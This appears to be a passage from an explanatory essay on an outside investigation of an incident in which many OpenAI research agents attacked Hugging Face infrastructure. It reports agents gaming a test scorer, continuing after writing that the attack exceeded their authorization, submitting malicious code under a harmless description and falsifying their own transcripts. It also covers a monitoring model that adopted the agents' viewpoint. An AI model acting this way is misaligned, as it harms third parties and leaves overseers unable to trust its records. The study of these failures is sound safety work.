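*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its original chain of thought.

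In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test and might not have considered this cheating. Wijk and colleagues reached a different view on both points from the transcripts.

An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks. Agents on the board soon found a way to work out the correct flag without exploiting the program. But they had read the paper describing the test, and wrote that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would help them understand it. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had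 worked out.

This sequence of events supports the explanation without relying entirely on the agents' stated reasons. An agent seeking only the correct flag already had a way to get it. Some agents also gathered information about the scorer for the others, at the risk of failing their own tasks. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when a search found no connection to the test, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

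To see how common this motive was, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack around the peak hour for new participants. Sol labelled every reason each agent seemed to have.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
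| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The numbers add up to 367, or nearly four reasons per agent on average. When Sol was limited to one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The two groups would be about equal if 15 of the 60 scorer labels belonged in the other group. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels in detail, and they thought these two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might look for the record of another run because it could reveal how the scorer worked.

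The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions is more direct. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. The investigators found no case of an agent concluding that the attack was an intended part of the task, but they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question.

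In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions a byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. This description fits the findings about the scorer but is less specific, since it would also be true if the agents had mainly been trying to get answers.

### What the transcripts could not settle

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of Sol. They found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

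During their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. After receiving a nearly complete set, they discovered that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts to make it look as if the agents had run different commands or received different results. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skilful ones.

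OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they mention. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed each other's instructions, but the investigators couldn't pursue this. According to The Decoder, METR wants full inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

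It is also uncertain whether the reasoning the agents wrote down caused them to join. They had little apparent motive to disguise it. Many tried to tamper with the record of their actions to deceive the scorer, but the investigators found no evidence that they tried to do the same with their chains of thought. Still, reasoning models often omit something that changed their answer, even with no obvious reason to hide it.

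Suppose an agent reads hundreds of messages about the attack, writes that Hugging Face may have information about the scorer, and joins it. The agent may have joined because it hoped to learn about the scorer. Or the messages alone may have led it to join, and it mentioned the scorer because the other agents kept mentioning it. The transcript would look the same in both cases.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could restart the agent many times from just before it joined, removing the messages in some runs and changing its written reasoning in others. They could also tell it that nobody would check how it got the flag. If it then submitted the flag and ignored Hugging Face, the explanation based on the scorer would have passed a much harder test. But Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either, because it had deactivated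 and encrypted the model after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but its results might not have applied to the model that did most of the work.

### If people had made the decision

Both incidents also involved human decisions. OpenAI's managers launched the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and OpenAI's staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

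An inquiry into that advice would rely on testimony and documents. Investigators could read the staff's messages, interview each person separately and compare their accounts. They could ask what else the staff had considered and follow up on vague replies. But the staff would know how things had turned out and might want to defend themselves. They could also be sincerely wrong, like the shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had influenced them. No log would show everything the staff had thought on 27 June, and nobody could rerun the situation with a more alarming warning to see whether they would have stopped the test.

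The investigators had a written record of nearly every agent that had used the message board, made before the outcome was known. They could search all of it for a particular motive, which is impossible with people. A rerun was also possible in principle, though it would have been harder than repeating a single answer because hundreds of agents had influenced each other. In practice, the advantage over a human inquiry depended on what OpenAI kept and whom it allowed to use it. For the GPT-4o update, the public has no log, only the company's account of its tests and its reasons for launching.

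### Cases that came to light because they went wrong

The investigations show that unexpected behaviour occurred and that some explanations fit the records better than others, but they don't show how often to expect it. Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for several hours, over 90 per cent joined the attack. This doesn't mean that 90 per cent of similar agents would attack a company in other circumstances.

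Even as an estimate for the same circumstances, the figure is less reliable than it looks because the agents' choices weren't independent. The agents were mostly copies of one model and read each other's messages. Adding more such agents soon stops improving the estimate. If the correlation between any two agents' choices were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, 533 agents would provide about as much information as five independent ones.

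We also know about these cases because they went wrong. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it explained the April update at length because it had to withdraw it. The company would have little reason to publish a similar investigation of an update that behaved as intended or had a fault too small for anyone to notice.

This makes it hard to judge the warnings that OpenAI discounted. In hindsight, the testers who felt that something was off seem perceptive. But suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers express doubts about 80 per cent of the bad ones and 30 per cent of the good ones. The chance that an update they doubt is bad is

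$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.23$$

or 23 per cent. If they doubted only 5 per cent of the good ones, it would be 64 per cent. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to block launches because of them if necessary. To know how many good updates this would delay, we would need a record of the doubts that testers expressed about updates that turned out well.
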